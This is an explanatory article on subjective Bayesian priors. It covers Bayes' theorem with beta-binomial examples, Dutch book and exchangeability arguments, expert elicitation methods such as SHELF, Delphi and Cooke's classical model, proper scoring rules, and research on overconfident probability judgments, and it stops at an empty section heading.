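# Prior Elicitation and the Transparency of Subjective Priors: Why Subjective Bayesian Models Resist Falsification

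## What is a subjective prior?

Bayesian statistics uses probability to express uncertainty about unknown quantities, such as the cure rate of a new drug or voter turnout in an election. An analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible value of the quantity is before the analyst takes the data at hand into account. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, called the posterior.

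A subjective prior, in the strict sense, is a probability distribution that represents one person's degrees of belief, and two people who know the same facts may hold different priors. Prior elicitation means questioning someone, usually an expert in the subject, and turning the answers into a distribution. Analysts can also build priors from earlier studies or formal rules. Statisticians have argued for most of a century about whether a subjective prior can be wrong, and about how much the person who holds it must explain to readers who do not share it.

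### Bayes's theorem and a worked example

Write θ for the unknown quantity and x for the data. Bayes's theorem is then

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(θ | x) is the posterior. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives each value of θ a weight, which is large if the value was plausible beforehand and also made the data probable. Dividing by p(x) rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley, a leading advocate of the subjectivist view, thought Bayes' theorem was perhaps the most important rule for understanding the real world, because it tells a scientist exactly how to take a new observation into account (Lindley, 1980, *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*).

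Suppose a doctor wants to learn a treatment's success rate, θ. The doctor thinks values near 0.5 are the most plausible and values near 0 or 1 are improbable, and expresses this belief as a Beta(2,2) distribution. A beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is determined by two positive numbers, α and β. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). For Beta(2,2), the density is proportional to θ(1−θ), which forms a low hump centered on 0.5.

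The doctor treats 10 patients and the treatment succeeds in 7. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³. Multiplying it by the prior gives θ⁸(1−θ)⁴, which is the shape of a Beta(9,5) distribution. Its mean is 9/14, or about 0.64, a little below the observed rate of 0.7.

Dogucu derives the general rule in *The Beta-Binomial Model* that a Beta(α, β) prior and x successes in n trials always lead to a Beta(α + x, β + n − x) posterior. Successes add to the first number and failures add to the second, so the prior's two numbers act like earlier observations. In its effect on the mean, Beta(2,2) is equivalent to 2 successes and 2 failures seen before the study. The posterior mean is a weighted average, with weight 4/14 on the prior mean of 0.5 and 10/14 on the observed 0.7. The doctor need not have seen any earlier patients, because the four are imaginary and their number measures how firmly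 the doctor holds the opinion.

Other people could bring different priors to the same ten patients. Two of the priors in the table below come from *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!* in which analysts disagree about the share of recent films that pass the Bechdel test (two women in the film talk to each other about something other than a man). The flat prior, Beta(1,1), belongs to an analyst with no idea what the share is, and Beta(14,1) belongs to an optimist. Beta(200,200) represents someone nearly certain that the rate is close to one half.

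| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior after 7 successes in 10 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | Beta(8,4) | 0.67 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | Beta(9,5) | 0.64 |
| Beta(200,200) | 0.50 | Beta(207,203) | 0.50 |
| Beta(14,1) | 0.93 | Beta(21,4) | 0.84 |

The doctor's prior also implies beliefs about data that nobody has seen yet. The prior predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible result, and the way to compute it is to average the likelihood over the prior:

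p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

The prior predictive distribution is the p(x) in the denominator of Bayes's theorem. For 7 successes in 10 under Beta(2,2), it equals 120 × B(9,5)/B(2,2), where 120 is the number of ways to arrange 7 successes among 10 patients and B is the beta function, with B(9,5) = 1/6435 and B(2,2) = 1/6. This comes to 0.112, so before treating anyone, the doctor gave this result a probability of about 11%. The doctor gave a probability of 3.8% to seeing no successes, whereas someone certain that the rate was exactly one half would have given it 0.1%. We can observe only patients' outcomes, not θ, and the prior predictive distribution turns an opinion about θ into probabilities for those outcomes.

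### Probability as a betting rate

This arithmetic doesn't require the prior to be anybody's belief, but subjectivist Bayesians interpret it as a person's degrees of belief. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, independently developed this interpretation in the 1920s. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave it a detailed axiomatic treatment in 1954, starting from a person's preferences among actions.

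On this account, a person's probability for an event is the rate at which that person would bet on it. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.4 regards 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and would buy or sell at that price. Lindley offers a version in which no money changes hands. A person compares two gambles for the same prize, one won by drawing a white ball at random from an urn of 40 white and 60 black balls, the other won if it rains. If the person is indifferent between them, that person's probability of rain is 0.4. Lindley points out that an observer can test whether the person really is indifferent. In that sense, the probability is a measurable fact about the person.

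Subjectivists require only that a person's probabilities be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at the person's own rates guarantees a loss. In Lindley's example, a geneticist knows that a plant must flower red, pink or white, and gives red a probability of 0.4 and pink 0.2. Coherence then requires a probability of 0.6 for "red or pink". If the geneticist says 0.5 instead, a bookmaker can sell the geneticist a ticket that pays $1 on red for 40 cents and one that pays $1 on pink for 20 cents, and buy from the geneticist a ticket that pays $1 on "red or pink" for 50 cents. The geneticist has paid 60 cents and received 50. If the plant flowers red or pink, the geneticist wins $1 and owes $1. If it flowers white, no ticket pays. Either way, the geneticist loses 10 cents.

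Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if a person's betting rates break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those rates guarantees one side a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, no such set exists if the rates obey the axioms, at least with suitable limits on which bets count. With conditional bets, which are called off unless a stated event happens, the argument also covers Bayes's theorem.

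The argument is stronger as a point about consistency, which is how Ramsey and de Finetti both understood it, than as a warning about losing money. A ticket on red together with a ticket on pink is the same as a ticket on "red or pink", but the geneticist has priced them differently. The warning about money is weak because the geneticist can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every ticket would guarantee the geneticist a profit.

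De Finetti opened his *Theory of Probability* in 1974 with the line "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, Costa (2026) explains from the line's context that De Finetti was denying that probabilities are properties of the world in the way that masses and temperatures are. He accepted them as coherent degrees of belief, though many readers took him to be dismissing probability altogether.

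Coherence only rules out some combinations of beliefs. All four priors in the table and their posteriors are coherent, although the posterior means range from 0.50 to 0.84. The statistician David Spiegelhalter remarks in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* that he would be a poor judge of probability if he were 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof. He would still be coherent if he gave the remaining 0.1% to the alternative. Poirier (2010) concedes in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, a primer written from a subjectivist perspective, that coherent beliefs are not guaranteed to predict well.

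De Finetti did not regard this freedom as a defect. *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951) argues that earlier Bayesians got into trouble by looking for the one prior that reason requires. If priors are instead "expressions of one's own belief, which cannot be unknown to oneself", Bayes's theorem applies in every case. De Finetti also gave flat priors such as Beta(1,1) no special standing. He argued that spreading belief evenly over the possible values is an opinion like any other, and that it differs from having no opinion, just as believing that the temperature is zero degrees differs from not knowing the temperature.

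### Exchangeability and the unknown rate

De Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist, but the doctor's prior was a distribution over the treatment's "true" success rate, θ, and θ looks very much like an objective probability. His answer to this difficulty rests on a judgment he called exchangeability.

A person judges a series of observations exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the probability of the series. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Under exchangeability, the sequences 011, 101 and 110 must have the same probability because each contains two successes. The doctor's Beta(2,2) prior gives each of them 0.1. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the trials were independent with a known rate, the doctor could learn nothing about later patients from earlier ones. With Beta(2,2), the first patient has a 0.5 probability of recovering, and if the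 first recovers, the second has a 0.6 probability.

Judging the trials exchangeable also greatly reduces how many numbers a person has to state. Assigning a probability to every possible sequence of 10 successes and failures takes 1,023 separate numbers without that judgment and 10 with it.

De Finetti's representation theorem concerns an endless sequence of such yes-or-no observations. If a person judges the sequence exchangeable, then there must be a distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular sequence of n results with s successes,

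p(sequence) = ∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(n−s) dF(θ)

The right-hand side is what the doctor would write after assuming that the treatment has an unknown success rate θ with prior F, and that patients' results are independent given θ. So a person who judges the observations exchangeable can reason as if these assumptions were true, without believing in an objective rate. Poirier stresses that the prior follows from the theorem, whereas most textbooks assume it. For the subjectivist, θ is a convenient fiction, and F describes the person's beliefs about the proportion of successes in a very long run of observations.

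Real sequences are finite, and de Finetti's theorem can fail for short ones. If both balls are drawn from an urn holding one red and one black, the orders red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws gives zero probability both to two reds and to two blacks. The error is small for a few observations from a long sequence. Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that the first k of n exchangeable observations, each with c possible values, lie within a total variation distance of 2ck/n of such a mixture. For 10 patients out of a possible 10,000, with two possible outcomes each, the bound is 0.004.

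Spiegelhalter uses the theorem to argue that it is often useful to act as if objective probabilities exist, even though they may not. Costa objects that this makes probability a convenient fiction, whereas for de Finetti anyone who wants to avoid incoherence must follow its rules. The two positions are more compatible than this objection suggests, because a person can treat the unknown rate as a fiction and the rules of probability as binding, and the theorem connects the two.

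The theorem also explains a confusing difference in how people use the word "prior". Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, note that de Finetti used it for every probability that a person assigns from information outside the data. This includes the sampling model, meaning the assumed form of the data for a given θ, as well as the distribution over θ. In the doctor's case, it includes both Beta(2,2) and the judgment that the patients are exchangeable. Most Bayesians today use the word only for the distribution over θ.

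### Three kinds of Bayesian

Bayesians disagree about what a prior is. Subjectivists treat it as one person's degrees of belief, constrained only by coherence. Objectivists hold that people with the same information should have the same prior; the physicist E. T. Jaynes is the best-known modern defender of this view. Falsificationist Bayesians test the whole model, including the prior, against data and may reject it. Gelman and Hennig apply this label to work by Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

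For a subjectivist, a prior reports what a person believes. It can be incoherent, as the geneticist's prices were, or it can misreport the person's beliefs if the questioning went badly. Neither fault depends on the facts about the treatment or the patients. A doctor's prior can avoid both even if the doctor's beliefs are far from the truth, and Gelman and Hennig argue that observations cannot then falsify it.

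## How is a person's belief turned into a distribution?

The doctor in the worked example already had a Beta(2,2) prior. An actual oncologist may have a good sense of how often a new drug will shrink tumors but not know which beta distribution expresses it. Finding that distribution usually takes an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who asks the questions and builds the statistical model.

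In *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) consider an elicitation successful if the distribution faithfully represents the expert's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. They concede that this standard is hard to apply, because the only way to learn what someone believes is to use some method of elicitation. In their four-stage process, the analyst sets up the problem, questions the expert, fits a distribution to the answers, and then checks the fit with the expert, returning to an earlier stage if something looks wrong.

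### Setting up

The analyst must first decide what to ask about. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a British government project on health needs in 2035. The project needed the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over. O'Hagan split that number into the rate per thousand people in 2012, the percentage change in the rate by 2035, and the size of the age group in 2035. Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the population, so the experts had to judge only the percentage change. They also had to agree on its exact definition, since two people who read a question differently will seem to disagree about the answer.

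O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts, and advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another expert. Before the meeting, the organizers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier. Without one, experts tend to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often recent work or their own. The experts also need training, including a practice elicitation. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote elicitation, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

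### Asking the questions

Suppose the oncologist is judging the new drug's response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumors shrink. O'Hagan prefers to start with a plausible range, so she writes down a lower and an upper bound such that a value outside them would greatly surprise her. To test the bounds, the analyst asks her to imagine a report that the true rate lies just outside them. If she would conclude that the report must be mistaken, the bounds are wide enough. The range comes first because people who begin with a single best guess tend to stay too close to it.

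The analyst then finds the median and quartiles by bisection, repeatedly dividing a range into two equally likely parts. The median is the value at which she would be equally happy to bet on either side, say 0.35. The analyst asks her to suppose that the rate is below 0.35 and to divide that lower part in the same way, which gives the lower quartile, say 0.28. Dividing the upper part gives the upper quartile, say 0.42. These three values define four intervals that she considers equally probable, and she has not had to state any probabilities. A variant uses tertiles, two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts.

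In the roulette method, the analyst divides the plausible range into about ten bins and the expert distributes chips among them. With 20 chips, each represents a probability of 5%. The oncologist might put 1 chip on rates from 0.1 to 0.2, 5 on the next bin, 8 on 0.3 to 0.4, and then 5 and 1 on the two bins above that. These chips give the same median and quartiles as her answers by bisection. Experts find the method easy, but O'Hagan doesn't recommend it, because people tend to spread their chips too evenly and are tempted to arrange them in a pleasing shape.

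The analyst can also ask for a mean and a standard deviation. This makes the arithmetic of the next stage simple, but it requires an expert who can think in standard deviations. All the leading procedures that O'Hagan reviews ask instead for quantiles, such as the median and quartiles.

### Fitting a distribution and checking it

Five chips here and eight there are not yet a prior. The analyst usually picks a family of distributions, such as the betas for a proportion, and looks for the member that agrees best with the answers. With a mean and a standard deviation, there is a formula. A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean m = α/(α+β) and variance s² = m(1−m)/(α+β+1). Solving for the two parameters gives

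α + β = m(1−m)/s² − 1, α = m(α+β), β = (1−m)(α+β)

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026), which describes a software package for clinical trials, uses a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for a response rate. Then m(1−m) = 0.2275 and s² = 0.01, so α + β = 0.2275/0.01 − 1 = 21.75. Multiplying this sum by 0.35 and 0.65 gives α = 7.61 and β = 14.14. Under this distribution, the response rate has a 95% probability of being between 0.17 and 0.56 (the 95% credible interval). The chips have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.099, so the oncologist's answers lead to almost the same prior in all three formats.

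A distribution seldom fits an expert's quantiles exactly. In one of Penn's examples, an expert gives a 25% chance that the rate is below 0.20, 60% that it is below 0.35, and 80% that it is below 0.50. A beta distribution has only two parameters to match these three judgments. The common solution, as Pitcan (2026) explains in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, is to choose the parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the expert's cumulative probabilities and the fitted ones. Pitcan instead proposes that experts name example values and say how plausible each one is, and that the analyst fit the height of the density at those points.

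The expert then needs to see what the fitted distribution implies, including consequences that she never considered. Under Beta(7.61, 14.14), the oncologist would have to accept the following:

- The chance that the drug works in more than half of patients is between 7% and 8%.
- Among the next 10 patients, the chance that nobody responds is 3%, and the chance that 7 or more respond is 5%.
- Her opinion has the weight of about 22 imaginary patients, because α + β plays that role in the posterior mean. If 7 of the first 10 real patients responded, she should expect a rate of 0.46 from then on.

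The last point may surprise her, because after such a result she would expect more than half of patients to respond. Her opinion is then weaker than a standard deviation of 0.10 suggests. With 0.15 instead, α + β falls to 9.1, the same 7 responses move the mean to 0.53, and the chance that none of 10 patients responds rises to 6%. If she is comfortable with these consequences, the analyst keeps the revised prior, and otherwise they try again.

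O'Hagan's workshop went through the same kind of revision. The analyst's software first fitted a Student-t distribution, a symmetric bell shape with heavy tails, and the group rejected it because their beliefs were lopsided. A lognormal distribution fitted better, but O'Hagan pointed out that it gave zero probability to any fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness. The experts decided they could ignore that possibility. After such a choice, no later data can give those values any weight, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the likelihood by a prior of zero.

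All of these checks compare the distribution with the expert's own opinion. The oncologist rejected a standard deviation of 0.10 before anyone had treated a patient, because it didn't match what she believed.

### Asking about data instead of parameters

The response rate is easy to ask about because a clinician has some idea of what it means, but many models contain parameters that nobody outside statistics has an opinion on. An alternative is predictive elicitation, in which the expert answers questions about observable outcomes and the analyst works back to a prior that implies those answers.

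In the simplest case, the analyst asks the oncologist for the probability that the next patient responds, and she says 0.35. The analyst then asks for the probability that a second patient responds if the first one does. Under a beta prior the answer is (α+1)/(α+β+1), which is 0.379 for Beta(7.61, 14.14). The two answers determine α and β without any reference to an unknown rate. But the second answer has to be very precise. If she rounds it up to 0.40, her opinion has the weight of 12 imaginary patients instead of 22, and if she says 0.36, it has the weight of 64.

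This is an extreme example of a trade-off that Bockting and Bürkner (2025) describe in *elicito*. Experts find it easier to answer questions about outcomes than about parameters, but their answers about outcomes often constrain the prior only loosely, while answers about parameters constrain it well. Analysts can compensate by asking more questions about outcomes and using a computer to find the prior.

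Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, do this in five steps:

1. The analyst writes down the model and a family of priors. The numbers that pick out one prior from the family, such as α and β for the betas, are its hyperparameters, written together as λ.
2. The analyst divides the possible data into n categories that do not overlap, and the expert gives a probability for each.
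3. The analyst treats these answers as imprecise readings of the model's own prior predictive probabilities, P₁(λ), …, Pₙ(λ).
4. The computer searches for the λ that makes the expert's answers most probable.
5. The analyst examines how closely the resulting prior reproduces the answers.

For step 3, Hartmann and colleagues assume that the expert's probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the beta to several proportions that add up to 1:

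(p₁, …, pₙ) ~ Dirichlet(κP₁(λ), …, κPₙ(λ))

On average, the expert's answers then equal the model's probabilities, and the number κ controls how far the answers scatter around those probabilities. The estimate of κ is approximately (n−1)/2 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the expert's, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A large κ means the two match closely. A small κ can mean that the expert answered carelessly or that no prior in the chosen family expresses what the expert thinks.

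Hartmann and colleagues tried the method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a standard model of human growth. Everyone knows roughly how tall boys are at different ages, but some of the model's parameters have no everyday meaning. Each student gave six probabilities for male height at each of four ages (birth, 2½, 10 and 17½ years), and also answered direct questions about the parameters. The paper's main table compares one student's results with a published fit to real measurements. That fit puts adult height at 174.6 cm and height at a reference age in adolescence at 162.9 cm. The student's height probabilities gave 174.5 and 162.8, and the direct answers gave 176.2 and 129.1. The height probabilities did worse on one of the growth-rate parameters, giving 3.3 where the published fit and the direct answers both gave 1.2. The estimate of κ was 6.9 from the height probabilities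 and 1.2 from the direct answers.

With five users, this is more a demonstration than a test. Garthwaite and colleagues also judge a prior by how well it matches the person's beliefs, not by how close it is to real measurements, so a faithful prior for someone with mistaken ideas about height would be far from the published values. The students' own reports are more direct evidence of faithfulness. All five were more comfortable with questions about heights and more confident that the resulting prior matched their beliefs.

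Bockting and Bürkner's software, elicito, accepts answers about parameters, outcomes or anything else that the analyst can compute from the model. The program starts with a trial value of λ, draws parameters from that prior, and simulates data from them. It then computes the same summaries that the expert gave, such as quartiles, and measures the mismatch with a loss function:

L(λ) = Σ wₘ Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

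Here t̂ₘ is one of the expert's answers or a group of them, tₘ(λ) is its simulated counterpart, Dₘ measures the distance between them, and wₘ is a weight the analyst chooses. The program changes λ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats the cycle hundreds of times.

Bockting and Bürkner's toy example is a regression that compares three groups. An imaginary expert states quartiles for the outcome in each group (0.64, 1.22 and 1.89 in one of them) and for the share of variation that the groups explain (0.07, 0.23 and 0.61). From these 12 numbers the program has to find seven hyperparameters. Five runs with different starting values ended at nearly the same priors. Bockting and Bürkner then replaced the simple prior families with a neural network that can represent much more varied shapes. The runs again reproduced every answer, but the width of the priors differed between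 runs, so the expert's answers had not determined how wide the priors should be.

Other programs cover parts of the same work. PreliZ, for Python, handles both kinds of question, and the R package pbbo uses a different search method to find priors that match an expert's predictions. *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, another R package, fits distributions to a few judgments and reports the fitted probabilities and percentiles for the expert to check. Penn's bayprior adds comparisons with trial data and writes a report for regulators. In *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), Mikkola, Martin and colleagues judged that only a tiny fraction of the people who build Bayesian models used such tools. They blamed methods that suit only particular models, software that doesn't work with the programs people already use, and too few convincing success stories.

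### Why a proper scoring rule favors honest answers

Everything so far depends on the expert answering honestly. In principle, an analyst can encourage honesty with a scoring rule. This is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty by stating what they really believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecaster states a probability q for an event and pays (1−q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real degree of belief is p, the expected penalty is

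p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A person who reports any q other than p therefore expects a larger penalty.

Plausible alternatives can fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1−q if the event happens and q if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.7 and says so has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 1 instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.30, so this rule encourages exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. For a quantity with many possible values, analysts can use the negative logarithm of the density that the expert gave to the true value, which is also proper.

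The derivation assumes that the expert cares only about the expected penalty. A clinician who hopes that a trial will go ahead also cares how her answer affects that decision. The penalty also can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and nobody ever observes the exact response rate of a drug. An analyst can score the oncologist's predictions about the next 10 patients, but not her beliefs about the rate itself. The same problem arises when an analyst must decide which of several experts to trust.

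### Combining several experts

Analysts usually consult more than one expert and want a single distribution at the end. The simplest method is to average the experts' densities with weights that add up to 1, which gives a linear pool. In Penn's example, one clinician's prior for a response rate has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and another's has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With equal weights, the pool has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109. It is wider than either clinician's prior because it also includes the difference between their means.

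A logarithmic pool multiplies the densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product. For the same two clinicians, the pooled distribution has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of only 0.089, and is concentrated where their opinions overlap. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) preferred linear pooling in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, partly because a single expert who gives a value zero probability rules it out of a logarithmic pool, whatever the other experts believe.

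With a linear pool, the result can depend on whether the analyst combines the experts' distributions before or after updating on data. Suppose one expert is certain that a success rate is 0.2 and another is certain that it is 0.8. If an analyst pools them equally and then observes one success, the probability that the rate is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If each expert updates separately and the analyst pools afterwards, both experts remain certain and the probability stays at 0.5. O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements together.

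SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software for running an elicitation, usually with a group. Each expert first answers the questions privately, in the order described above. The analyst then reveals all the judgments, and the experts explain their reasons and argue about the evidence. Finally, the experts jointly judge what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe after seeing their judgments and hearing the discussion. The analyst does not ask them to agree with each other. O'Hagan thinks asking for agreement would produce an artificial compromise.

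For this last step, the analyst often asks for probabilities instead, so that people do not simply haggle over their earlier medians. In the 2014 workshop, the five experts gave RIO a probability of 0.2 that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had individually put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned this and the experts had reasons for it, but nobody wrote them down, and he accepts that a reader of the record will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

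Users of SHELF assume that experts disagree largely because they know different things or interpret the evidence differently, so discussion is worthwhile, and that the experts can fairly weigh any disagreement that remains. But a forceful or senior member may dominate the discussion, and the wish for agreement can make a group overconfident. The analyst has to watch for a joint distribution that is narrower than the spread of individual opinions without any argument to justify it. O'Hagan, who helped develop SHELF, reports that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution. This is evidence that the method is practical, but weaker evidence that the experts' own views came closer together, since O'Hagan expects them to leave with different beliefs.

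**Delphi.** In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, for two or more rounds. They gave estimates in the original version, but in the European Food Safety Authority's version they give distributions, and the analyst pools the final ones, for instance with equal weights. Delphi's users also assume that some disagreement comes from information the experts have not shared, but they worry more about social pressure and accept a more limited exchange of arguments to avoid it. A variant named IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has two rounds with a guided discussion between them. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare IDEA, SHELF and a modified Delphi with two other procedures for use in healthcare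 decisions.

Cooke's classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, weights experts by their performance on a test. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions and future changes as the questions of interest.

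Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. For each seed question, experts usually state the 5%, 50% and 95% points of their distribution. These create four bins, which should catch the true answers 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sₖ is the share of N true answers that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have, the calibration score is

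C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

The sum measures how far the expert's record departs from the stated probabilities, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared random variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is therefore a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the true answer and every expert's stated values, and widens it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this range that bin k occupies, the information for that question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), and the score is the average over all seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off so that the pooled distribution scores as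 high as possible when it is treated as another expert on the seed questions.

With 20 seed questions, the expected counts in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 gets a calibration score of 0.83. A more confident expert, whose narrow intervals miss 8 answers and produce counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, gets 0.006. Even if the confident expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets 98.6% of the weight. The weights depend mostly on calibration unless the experts are similarly well calibrated.

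The method thus assumes that experts disagree partly because some judge uncertainty better than others, and that performance on seed questions predicts performance on the real ones. O'Hagan doubts the use of the 5% and 95% points, because people tend to give much the same range whether they are asked for 95% certainty or near certainty. Calleo notes another criticism, that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. For example, an expert scores 0.24 if all 20 true values fall inside their 90% intervals, with 10 on each side of their medians. The expert could raise the score to 1 by deliberately giving absurd answers to two questions, so that one true value falls below its interval and one above. Cooke defends the method on the grounds that the combined score, with a suitable cut-off, is proper in the long run.

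Calleo warns that the chi-squared formula is valid only if the seed questions are independent. Questions about food prices might not be, since one currency shock can move many prices at once, and every expert who failed to foresee it will miss several questions in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations with dependent seeds, the standard test rejected as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also estimated the dependence in three social-science studies and found that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

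Subjectivists face a further difficulty, which O'Hagan puts as the question "Whose probability distribution is this?" A prior is supposed to be some person's degrees of belief, but SHELF's distribution belongs, at least notionally, to the imaginary RIO. A linear pool or one of Cooke's weighted averages may not match anyone's opinion, even that of an expert who contributed to it. Cooke calls the weighted pool "the decision maker", which suggests a solution. If the person who has to make the decision adopts the pooled distribution as a personal opinion, it is again a subjective prior, and it is that person's.

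## How accurate are elicited priors?

An elicitation can meet Garthwaite and colleagues' standard and still produce an inaccurate prior, because it may faithfully record a mistaken opinion. People who rely on a prior usually want it to be accurate too. For example, a hospital that plans a trial around the oncologist's prior needs the drug's actual response rate to be close to what she expected.

One outcome can't show whether an expert is a good judge of probabilities. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, point out that someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 has made no error if it turns out to be false. But if the same person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong. The person is poorly calibrated, because good calibration means that things given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time.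 Calibration can only be assessed over many judgments, so the evidence on accuracy is mostly about kinds of people and methods, and only indirectly about any particular prior. An expert's own confidence can't replace a record of judgments, since a coherent person always expects to be well calibrated, as the statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

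average penalty = c(1−c) + Σ wₜ(rₜ−cₜ)² − Σ wₜ(cₜ−c)²

Here c is the fraction of all forecast events that happened, rₜ is one of the probabilities the forecaster used, wₜ is the fraction of forecasts that used rₜ, and cₜ is the fraction of events forecast at rₜ that happened. The first term depends only on the events, the second penalizes poor calibration, and the third, called resolution, rewards the forecaster for separating likely events from unlikely ones.

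Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.21. A forecaster who correctly gives a 10% chance of rain on two thirds of days and a 70% chance on the rest is equally well calibrated, but has an average penalty of only 0.13. For a quantity such as a response rate, the equivalent of resolution is a narrow distribution. A good prior is as narrow as the expert's knowledge justifies, and the main problem with elicited priors is that they are narrower than that.

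### People's intervals are too narrow

Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people gave probabilities for things the researchers could check. In some, participants chose between two answers, for example whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and said how likely they were to be right. In others, they estimated quantities by giving values such as the 1% and 99% points of their distributions. Only 2% of the true values should fall outside those two points, but between 20% and 50% did in the studies reviewed.

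If people's errors follow a normal distribution, the stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.4. If the oncologist who gave a standard deviation of 0.10 were equally overconfident, her prior should have had one between 0.18 and 0.34, and her opinion should count as 1 to 6 imaginary patients instead of 22.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that most studies pooled many people's answers, sometimes to only a few questions. A short list can easily include too many misleading questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which make anyone with ordinary knowledge look overconfident. But the same bias appeared in nearly all the studies of quantities. A few studies found that practice helped somewhat. A 1981 update of the review added that overconfidence grows with task difficulty and that training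 improves calibration only to a limited extent.

One popular explanation for overly narrow intervals is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, though everyone could see that the number was irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman thought that intervals are too narrow because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. O'Hagan starts with a plausible range to avoid this.

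### The weather forecasters

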